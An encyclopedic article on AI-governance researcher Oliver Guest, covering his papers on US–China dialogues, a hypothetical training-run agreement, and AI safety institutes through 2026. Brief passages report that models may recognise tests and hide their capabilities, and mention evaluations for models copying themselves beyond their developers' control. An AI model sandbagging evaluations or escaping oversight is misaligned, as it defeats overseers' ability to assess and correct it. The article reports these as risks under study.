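# Oliver Guest: career and research on China and international AI governance

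## Education, career and co-authors

Oliver Guest is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies what advanced AI means for public policy and national security. He works on China's international engagement on AI and on how countries might work together to manage AI's most serious risks. Since 2023 he has written, mostly with co-authors, about how the United States and China might reach agreements or at least hold useful talks, about the government bodies that several countries have set up for AI safety, and about the Chinese institutions that do similar work.

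*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A *track II dialogue* is an unofficial discussion between private citizens of different countries (Guest and Williams 2024, *Topics for track IIs*). If some government officials also take part, diplomats call it track 1.5.

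An *AI safety institute* (AISI) is a government-backed body charged with understanding and reducing AI risks, whatever its official name. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note that some institutes focus on privacy, bias and abusive images, while others focus on attacks on critical infrastructure or on loss of control. The British and American institutes also carry out *safety evaluations*, which test AI systems for capabilities or tendencies relevant to a given risk. For instance, an evaluator might check whether a model has biological or cyber capabilities that an attacker could use.

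### Education and posts

According to his IAPS staff page (*Oliver Guest*), Guest took a BA in Modern Languages at the University of Cambridge and then an MA in Security Studies at Germany's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, where he specialised in emerging technologies and graduated at the top of his cohort.

In 2023 Guest was an Associate Researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank based in California, which gives him that title in its *Publications* beside a report on AI safety agreements between countries. By 31 October 2023, when he, Aird and Heide published *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), which advises people who organise unofficial talks, he was a Research Analyst at IAPS. His bylines from December 2023 and May 2024 give the same title, as does his staff page, which places him in the institute's international governance and China team. The latest confirmation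 of his post is IAPS's announcement of his June 2025 paper with Singer and Elmgren, which describes him as an IAPS researcher.

Guest's intended readers changed more than his subject did. He wrote *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023) for "longtermists", people who give great moral weight to the far future, and advised them on how much effort to devote to international agreements. The IAPS papers address a wider audience of dialogue organisers, funders and government officials. By May 2024, he and Zoe Williams were starting from the worries of national security policymakers.

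### IAPS and the Safe AI Forum

When Guest moved from Rethink Priorities to IAPS, he joined a closely connected organisation. Rethink Priorities announced the institute's launch in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and remains its fiscal sponsor, so IAPS operates within the charity's legal and administrative structure. The charity's operations department handles the institute's practical needs, and IAPS answers to the charity's board. IAPS accepts money only from non-profit philanthropic organisations and individual donors. Its refusal of for-profit funding has some bearing on Guest's work, since he and his colleagues often recommend obligations for AI companies.

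IAPS began with three teams, covering AI regulation, compute governance (policy on the chips and data centres that AI needs) and "International governance & China". Guest joined the third, whose brief fits his publications closely. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists the team's interests as international regimes for frontier AI, relations between China and the West over AI, and technical and policy developments inside China. The institute now files such work under International Strategy. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* lists that team's topics as competition between the United States and China, with its implications for global stability, and states' capacity to deal with AI, including AISIs and similar agencies.

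The institute's tone has changed along with the labels. At its launch, the institute said its mission was to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its newer description adds protecting innovation and presents coordination as a way to "navigate strategic competition with adversaries who may misuse AI". Guest studies cooperation with China at an organisation that also works on enforcing American chip export controls.

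Guest, Michael Aird and Fynn Heide wrote the 2023 report on dialogues. Heide is now executive director of the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that convenes scientists from different countries, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. The forum started in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its main activity is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme AI risks that has been held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. *Saad Siddiqui*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of one of the forum's researchers, describes the series as a track II dialogue between senior scientists from China and the West. The forum also does research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops, according to its *Our mission*.

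### Co-authors

Guest's most frequent co-author on institutions is Renan Araujo, a lawyer by training and a research manager at IAPS, where he leads the workstream on international AI governance. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (*Renan Araujo*) also lists an interest in "middle powers", countries that matter in world politics without being superpowers. He and Guest wrote a primer on the earliest AISIs with Kristina Fort. They also wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* with Sumaya Nur Adan (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a commentary that proposed priorities for the network ahead of its San Francisco meeting in November 2024.

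Guest's most frequent co-author on China is Karson Elmgren. The two surveyed Chinese counterparts to the AISIs in 2024 and wrote about them again a year later with Scott Singer. Elmgren was still at IAPS in July 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) listed him among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Just Security (*Scott Singer*) describes Singer as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, where he studies AI development and governance with a focus on China.

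Fynn Heide was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) when he and Guest wrote a report about dialogues in 2023. Michael Aird, the report's third author, was then acting co-director of IAPS. About six weeks later, Guest and Aird published *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a programme director at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The paper is about how governments and foundations should support technical safety research.

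### Main publications

| Date | Title | Co-authors | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* | none | Rethink Priorities | Chances of a US–China agreement on AI training runs |
| 31 October 2023 | *International AI safety dialogues* | Michael Aird, Fynn Heide | IAPS | Advice for organisers of unofficial talks |
| 14 December 2023 | *Safeguarding the safeguards* | Michael Aird, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | IAPS | How public bodies should support alignment research |
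| 2 May 2024 | *Topics for track IIs* | Zoe Williams | IAPS | Agenda items that reveal little sensitive information |
| 2024 | *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* | Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis (leads), Renan Araujo and others | Carnegie Endowment | How countries might assess the evidence jointly |
| 2024 | *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* | Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort | IAPS | The British, American and Japanese institutes |
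| 2024 | *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* | Karson Elmgren | IAPS | Chinese bodies that do similar work |
| 2024 | *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* | Sumaya Nur Adan, Renan Araujo | IAPS | The network's priorities and structure |
| 2024–25 | *The Future of the AI Summit Series* | a group led by Oxford Martin researchers | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The series of global AI summits |
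| 2024–25 | *Who should develop which AI evaluations?* | Renan Araujo, Joe O'Brien and others | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Dividing evaluation work among different actors |
| 16 June 2025 | *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* | Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren | Carnegie Endowment | Origins and role of China's counterpart to an AISI |

The report on agreements is the only one that presents Guest's views alone. His contribution to the large group papers is hard to separate from his co-authors'. IAPS has continued to publish on his subjects, with a proposal for a US–China dialogue on AI incidents and an account of the AI summit in India. Its publication list names no authors for either, so the Carnegie paper of June 2025 is the latest work that can be firmly attributed to him.

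### Safeguarding the safeguards

Unlike the other papers, the December 2023 paper has little to do with China. It is about alignment, which Guest and his colleagues define as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Alignment research lowers the risk of accidents and helps models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them better products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has been used both to improve summaries and to teach models to decline harmful requests. Companies already have good reason to pay for usefulness. Guest and his colleagues therefore argue that governments and foundations should first fund the work that reduces the most risk for each gain in usefulness, because companies are more likely to neglect it.

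The rest of the paper deals with four ways in which alignment work could backfire. Guest and colleagues call one of them the relative progress problem, in which safety work may speed up AI capabilities more than it strengthens safeguards. A model made more useful by safety work earns money for the next training run and helps engineers build its successor. Researchers may present capabilities work as safety work to win grants. Studies of a model's inner workings can suggest better designs, and warnings about powerful AI can tempt others to build it. Guest and colleagues expect these last two effects to be small, because many people already pursue capabilities deliberately and AI gets so much attention anyway. Their argument therefore rests mostly on commercial usefulness and misdirected grants. The point about AI helping to build AI has become stronger since then, as Casper and Mindermann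 report that developers now use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight work.

Alignment work may also create a false sense of security that leads people to skip precautions. Proposed remedies include outside auditors and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release. Later experience supports this worry. By 2026, Casper and Mindermann were treating models' awareness of being tested as a practical obstacle to evaluation, since a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

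The "dangerous valley" is the least intuitive of the four, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a system and would bear a tenth of the damage from any accident, while society as a whole would gain 30. If the expected damage is 200, the developer's share is 20, which exceeds its gain, so it doesn't release the system. Alignment work then cuts the expected damage to 60. The developer's share falls to 6, so it releases the system, and society loses 60 to gain 30. Safer technology has led to a worse outcome because the developer bears only a tenth of the damage. More alignment work would eventually bring the expected damage below society's gain, but Guest and colleagues also recommend that regulators license releases, so that a company can't decide the acceptable level of risk for everyone else. They also recommend strong security around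 model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), to prevent a more reckless actor from stealing and releasing them.

In the remaining case, the "bad principal problem", the system does what its developer wants, but the developer means harm. Better alignment only makes such a system more effective at causing that harm. Guest and colleagues propose keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models. Limiting release may delay these actors only briefly, since Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Beyond prevention, Guest and colleagues propose criminal penalties and better defences across society.

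They don't try to measure the size of these effects, and they rank the four only roughly. They conclude that, with precautions, public support for alignment research should do far more good than harm. One precaution is to share findings that could also advance capabilities only with people who work on reducing risks, perhaps through national AISIs. They concede that restricting findings in this way goes against scientific openness, makes results harder to check, and will often be the wrong choice. Guest returned to this problem in May 2024, when he and Williams asked what American and Chinese experts could safely tell each other.

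## International agreements and US–China dialogues

In his earliest report on US–China cooperation, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Guest examined how likely the two countries were to agree on limits to the training of dangerous AI systems, and what people could do in advance to make an agreement more likely.

### CHARTS

Guest analysed a hypothetical agreement that he named "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards", or CHARTS. Its members would ban governments and companies from large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI. Regulators would judge a run's danger by indirect signs, such as the computing power it needed or its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Members would check each other's compliance through chips that log their own activity, inspections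 of data centres and some study of models' inner workings. They would also cooperate to keep AI chips from non-members, so that nobody could move a dangerous run abroad.

The design draws heavily on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for a similar regime to check training runs. Shavit also discussed how a single country could apply such rules at home, whereas Guest concentrated on whether countries would sign an international agreement. Guest thought CHARTS would be very beneficial but made little attempt to show it. He chose the United States and China because dangerous training runs seemed especially likely there and their rivalry could push developers to race.

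Guest didn't think either government would accept such costly restrictions in the political climate of early 2023. He thought a "risk awareness moment" would have to come first, a point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". Each moment is specific to an audience, such as a country's policy elite or its general public. Guest preferred the term to "warning shot" because concern can build gradually, without any single alarming accident.

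CHARTS would need an awareness moment among policy elites, and probably among the public too, in at least one of the two countries. One country might be enough, since a worried government could offer the other concessions on unrelated issues in return for joining. But Guest thought an agreement much more feasible if both countries were worried. He expected their awareness moments to come close together, because a serious accident or an influential publication would reach people in both. He was about 70% confident that if American policy elites had such a moment, their Chinese counterparts would have one within a year. His forecasts therefore assume that both countries have had one.

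Guest considered four possible formats for negotiation and favoured one with two steps, though he gave only even odds that it was the most workable. The United States and its allies would first agree informally on what they wanted, then negotiate with China. He put the chance of the first step at 60% and the chance that serious talks with China would follow at 70%, or roughly 40% for both. The estimate assumes a hard push from longtermists as well as the awareness moments. Guest admits that it rests mostly on introspection, because he found no good data on how often proposed agreements come about. His main reasons for doubt were distrust of China's compliance, the burden of intrusive inspections and governments' wish to keep their freedom of action.

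### Would there be enough time?

Guest had better evidence on how long negotiations take. He averaged five groups of past agreements, with a weight for each.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
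| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, or about 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept international inspections. Guest expected fear of catastrophe to speed up negotiations, and estimated that it would take about four years to get from the awareness moments to a signed agreement, with a 90% range of two to eight years. He thought it about 70% likely that countries would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing.

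Four years may be too long to wait for an agreement, because at some "point of no return", possibly well before a catastrophe, people would lose the ability to meaningfully reduce AI risks. Guest did not estimate when that point would come, so he gave no overall probability of an agreement being reached before it.

Another forecaster, who discussed the question with Guest, later tried to fill the gap. The forecaster put the chance that policy elites had already had their awareness moment at 44% for the United States and 57% for China (54% in the forecast's own summary). If they had not, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that they would by 2026. The forecaster initially guessed that negotiations would take one or two years, but adopted Guest's estimate of four and added six to twelve months to get inspections working.

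The forecaster then considered three developments that would make CHARTS useless. AI might become so efficient that controls on chips no longer mattered, AI systems might take over political institutions, or economies might come to depend on AI too heavily to restrain it. The forecaster gave this economic dependence a 60–80% chance and expected it about two years before "transformative AI", which would raise world economic growth from 2–3% to more than 20% a year. The forecaster concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time for CHARTS.

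That figure is a judgement, since the forecaster never shows how the separate estimates combine. The forecast also leaves out public opinion, although Guest thought public concern was probably necessary. Its weakest point is the date of transformative AI, for which the forecaster drew on a literature review with a median of 2045. If an awareness moment comes in 2026, talks take four years and inspections take another year to set up, CHARTS would be in place in 2031. If economic dependence rules out such an agreement two years before transformative AI, CHARTS would be in time only if transformative AI comes after about 2033. Expecting transformative AI sooner therefore implies a chance well below 40%.

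Guest's practical advice depends less on these numbers. He thought researchers should immediately start developing and testing ways to monitor computing power, because CHARTS and several other possible agreements could not be enforced without them. He was somewhat less sure about helping technical experts in different countries reach a shared understanding of misalignment, and about getting governments to make and keep promises on lower-stakes matters such as autonomous weapons. Of the roughly 100 people then working on AI governance from a longtermist perspective, he would have assigned about eight to research international agreements, draft concrete proposals and watch for political openings. A campaign for CHARTS would need 20 to 30 people, so he advised against starting one unless a large part of the field was willing to join.

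### How to run an unofficial dialogue

Guest's next report, with Aird and Heide, was about shared understanding among experts. It focused on track II dialogues in which mainly technical experts from American and Chinese institutions discuss catastrophic risks from misaligned AI. Guest and his colleagues thought participants would understand the risks better and could influence their own institutions, and that the meetings could help lead to formal cooperation. A public statement afterwards might also weaken the belief, in either country, that precautions are pointless because the other side will take none.

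Little had been written about such events, so the authors based their advice on comparable meetings, handbooks by experienced organisers of track II talks, and their own knowledge of AI governance. The comparable meetings were chiefly the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear disarmament, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA. None of this evidence fits perfectly. The handbooks are mostly about ending violent conflicts, and the authors say they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

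Pugwash's funding hurt its credibility in the United States. It took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. To protect the credibility of US–China talks, Guest and colleagues recommend funders without a partisan reputation, participants with varied views of the other country, and a neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland. Experts from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, but many of the best qualified come from American allies, so including them could make the meeting look skewed against China.

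The paper recommends that participants in dialogues investigate technical questions together instead of bargaining. They should be free to repeat what they hear, but not to reveal who said it. When a discussion gets stuck, a smaller group with something in common may make more progress. One of the handbooks suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners, for example, might make progress where their full delegations cannot. Jointly written glossaries would also help, because some AI safety terms have different shades of meaning in English and Chinese.

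The authors also warn that a dialogue could do harm in three ways. Discussing how dangerous AI might become can make people more eager to build it. Participants may lose influence at home if others accuse them of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. Researchers may also accidentally reveal how to build more capable systems. The authors suggest keeping military uses of AI largely off the agenda, making clear that all participants speak only for themselves, and setting rules against sharing technical details.

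### What to put on the agenda

The 2024 brief is about the last of these dangers, which Guest and Williams divide in two. *Proliferation* is the spread of information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* is the spread, against a government's wishes, of information about how capable a country's or developer's AI already is. An American researcher would risk proliferation by explaining a new training method, and unintended disclosure by mentioning that an unreleased model had become good at hacking, even without explaining how it worked.

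Guest and Williams recommend topics under seven headings:

- **Developers' practices:** lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and company safety frameworks, and new practices worth adopting.
- **National rules:** lessons from each country's regulation, and which risks a country can handle alone.
- **International rules:** which risks need joint action, what institutions or agreements would help, and "red lines" that no developer should cross.
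- **Non-proliferation:** norms for publishing research, joint efforts to keep dangerous AI from third parties, and ways to share AI's benefits despite such limits.
- **Details of the risks:** possible routes to a catastrophe, and the implications of recent published research.
- **Technical safety methods:** work that adds little to a model's usefulness, such as detecting anomalous behaviour, preventing AI systems from seeking power, and keeping systems safe when they interact.
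- **Safety evaluations:** standards for testing, and technical details of tests for abilities that would help AI escape human oversight.

The last item shows how Guest and Williams separate safe topics from risky ones. They recommend sharing technical details of tests for whether a model can copy itself onto a server outside its developer's control, but not of tests for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators testing for biological weapons risk often use prompts or extra training to bring out the model's full ability, so a good description of the test partly explains how to produce the dangerous capability. A government would have good reason to keep that from a rival. A rival would find it hard to turn a model's ability to copy itself against another country, and everyone gains if developers notice that ability before release.

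Guest and Williams see risks in this topic. Methods for measuring how well a model acts on its own can help people build better AI agents for any purpose. And if a test makes sense only for very capable models, anyone who describes it reveals that they probably have one. Most of the other topics are low-risk only if participants stick to public information, which can also make the conversation less useful. Guest and Williams don't say how much risk a good discussion is worth.

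Saad Siddiqui, whom Guest and Williams thank for comments, later took a different approach to choosing topics. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in their original languages. They looked for overlap in the risks described and the remedies proposed, and found it on subjects including transparency and reliability. This approach works well with Guest and Williams's search for topics that experts can discuss without revealing secrets, because discussing published documents reveals few. But the two sides may not act on what they agree on paper, and the concerns they share may be less urgent than those they dispute.

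### Objections to dialogue

Many critics worry first about leaks. Guest and colleagues reply that a dialogue adds little to the existing flow of information. Researchers who want to share a discovery can already publish it, and those who want to keep it secret will presumably do so at a dialogue too, especially in front of a rival country's experts. This argument is persuasive about deliberate sharing but less so about accidental disclosures, which is why the 2024 brief concentrates on the agenda. Guest and Williams set aside the risk that attending makes a participant an easier target for spies.

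Another complaint is that talks achieve little. In response, Guest and colleagues can point to Pugwash, which historians credit with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and to Asilomar, which produced recommendations that America's National Institutes of Health adopted. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that the parallels are limited, since Chinese scientists played little part in Pugwash and only five of the 139 participants they counted at Asilomar came from Soviet institutions.

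More recent dealings between Washington and Beijing are discouraging. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a time when China's military did not connect a call on an existing hotline, and a short-lived, unenforceable 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of reducing risks with China, and China has a similar problem. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants know how little influence their counterparts may have, which prevents disappointment but doesn't give anyone more authority.

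Sceptics also suspect that a government could use talks to appear responsible while racing to develop AI. Neither report answers this directly. Guest and Williams mention a related complaint from American policymakers, that Washington has to make concessions to China just to get a meeting, and accept that some readers may reject dialogues for that reason. CHARTS contains a better answer because inspectors could check whether a country was keeping its word, whereas an unofficial dialogue has no comparable check.

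Some supporters of official talks see an intelligence benefit. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. For China, this is unintended capabilities disclosure, so Chinese participants have the same reason to be careful.

### Official talks in 2026

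American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, less than two weeks after Guest and Williams published their brief. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. Keeping dangerous AI from third parties is also one of the topics Guest and Williams recommend.

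The new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the two sides kept US chip export controls out of the discussion. Guest and Williams had also left export controls aside because they were unsure whether discussing them would be productive. By 26 September, the governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

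IAPS had proposed a standing dialogue on AI incidents, modelled on a US–China arrangement for avoiding military accidents at sea. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren wrote the proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, and Guest had no part in writing it.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. This agenda is close to what Guest and his co-authors recommended for unofficial talks, but it falls well short of CHARTS because neither government has offered to limit its training runs or accept inspections. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted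 to preserve American leadership in AI, which suggests that the White House has not had the kind of awareness moment that Guest thought an agreement like CHARTS would require.

Even the incident channel was incomplete just before the Shenzhen summit. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff it, how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one.

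## AI safety institutes and shared scientific assessments

An incident channel or an inspection regime needs officials who can test an AI system and interpret the results. By 2024, governments were creating AI safety institutes to do this work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes what the earliest institutes had in common, partly to help governments that were considering creating their own.

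### The first wave

By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar body: the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" because all three owed a lot to the British initiative that led to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain created a taskforce on the most advanced models in April 2023 and later turned it into a safety institute. The United States announced its institute at the time of the summit, and Japan followed in February 2024.

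Each of these institutes was a technical government body that worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate. Araujo and colleagues consider these features strengths. A government body can obtain sensitive information from other agencies, and companies have a reason to let it test their models, since refusing might bring stricter rules. A narrow technical mission makes it easier to work quickly and to hire leading researchers. The American institute, for example, recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An institute without regulatory power also avoids much of the procedure and political conflict that regulators face.

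The EU AI Office has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, but Araujo and colleagues leave it out of the group because it regulates the EU's whole AI market. They also leave out France, which gave more weight to innovation, and find too little public information to classify the Canadian and Singaporean bodies. They think France might start a second wave of institutes that pay more attention to AI's benefits, which could appeal to developing countries.

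### Evaluations and the three core functions

Araujo and colleagues identify research, standards and cooperation as the three core functions of the first wave. Safety evaluations are part of all three. Researchers design the tests and use them to find out what models can do. Once a test is reliable, it can become part of a standard, with an agreed response if a model fails. Shared tests also give governments and companies a common way to discuss risk. Each function also includes other work, such as the American institute's draft guidelines on preventing misuse and model theft. Guest and Elmgren used the same functions to look for Chinese bodies that do similar work.

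The British institute did all three. Its researchers tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could act autonomously in ways that people might struggle to control, or were vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They also studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. To help develop standards, the institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It left official standard-setting to Britain's AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute. As part of its cooperative work, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the American institute.

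By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had said it would not do research and development, so it seemed likely to rely on tests designed elsewhere. The claim that evaluations were the core of the first wave of institutes therefore rested mostly on one institute's record and the intentions of the other two.

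### Criticisms of the model

Some critics thought the institutes specialised too much. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued that developers can game safety tests, that the tests neglect bias and fairness, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects once people use it. Other critics, especially in the United States, feared that a focus on safety would hold back innovation. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish their priorities and explain what they will address later. This would help with complaints about neglected subjects, but it wouldn't stop developers from gaming the tests. That objection has become more serious since then because models have become better at detecting when they are being tested.

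Another criticism was that AISIs duplicate the work of existing bodies. Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already write technical standards, and China and many developing countries prefer to work through the United Nations. Araujo and colleagues reply that established organisations are often too slow for AI and that some duplication provides an extra line of defence. They suggest combining the institutes' expertise with the legitimacy of wider bodies, although this could slow the institutes down.

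*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) examines this trade-off in more detail. Guest mentored the project but is not an author. Fort compares three groups of countries that could develop standards together. A group of mostly Western-aligned countries would have speed and expertise but little legitimacy, so it would suit subjects such as safety thresholds for frontier models. A global group would have legitimacy but would be slow and less expert. Fort rates a group that includes the United States and China between the other two on speed and legitimacy, and suggests it work on plans for responding to AI incidents. The two countries chose a similar subject for their official talks in 2026.

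The institutes could also duplicate one another's work. Araujo and colleagues suggest that each specialise according to its country's strengths. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important in the chip supply chain, could work on compute governance, while Britain and Canada could concentrate on research. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation would make it harder to share information, especially between an institute that only does research and one that belongs to a regulator.

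The remaining criticism is that an institute relying on companies for access to their models may become reluctant to criticise them, and that voluntary testing may weaken the demand for binding rules. Araujo and colleagues recommend that institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies. They also see a case for giving institutes regulatory powers, since a regulator with its own technical experts might write better rules, and they don't settle which arrangement is preferable.

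### The International Network

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to link their institutes and similar offices, according to the Network's *Mission Statement* (2024). In the commentary they wrote before the launch, Adan and colleagues, including Guest, argue that the Network should choose urgent work that suits technical agencies and benefits from collaboration. They recommend work on evaluations, information sharing and standards for company safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a developer will take as its models become more capable. Several companies had promised to publish such frameworks, but there was little agreement on what they should contain.

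Adan and colleagues thought members could safely share testing software and definitions of AI incidents. They were more cautious about sharing model designs and techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, for the same reasons that Guest and Williams had wanted to keep such details out of US–China dialogues. Test results were a harder case because sharing them would save work and inform countries without access to the models, but companies might stop volunteering for tests if the results went to ten governments.

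Adan and colleagues propose three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote, countries with newer efforts would join working groups without a vote, and outside experts would attend as observers. China could have a non-voting place, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers. Companies could also be observers, but Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Such access would increase the risk of leaks, and the Network can't pressure companies the way the British and American governments can pressure those in their jurisdictions.

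The Network's members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and concentrated on the science of evaluations, according to the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. This fits part of the commentary's advice, but the Network still has the same ten members, which do not include China. In February 2025 China launched its own counterpart to an AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

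### The British and American institutes since 2024

The UK government announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025, along with a team to study criminal misuse of AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists were not there to judge freedom of speech, bias or discrimination. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study.

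How much the new name changed is disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start, and the tests that Araujo and colleagues describe mostly support this. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the researchers who had criticised safety testing as too narrow in 2024. These critics thought the new name made that problem worse.

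The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and became companies' main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted Lutnick saying it would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

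By November 2026 the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

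Much of the 2024 description still fits. Both institutes are technical government bodies without regulatory powers, and their remits still include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Araujo and colleagues expected the lack of regulatory powers to keep institutes out of politics, but it has not protected the American one. They also recommended transparency as a safeguard against industry influence. The American institute's silence removes that safeguard, and critics now worry that it could soften its findings to please technology companies. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might bring it more prominence and money.

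The American centre may also have less leverage over companies. Araujo and colleagues assumed that developers would cooperate partly to avoid stricter rules, but in September 2026 Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. That month the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

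### Who should assess the evidence?

At Bletchley, governments commissioned an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, with support from the British institute. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) considers what should follow that report. Guest is one of the paper's 24 authors, and it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

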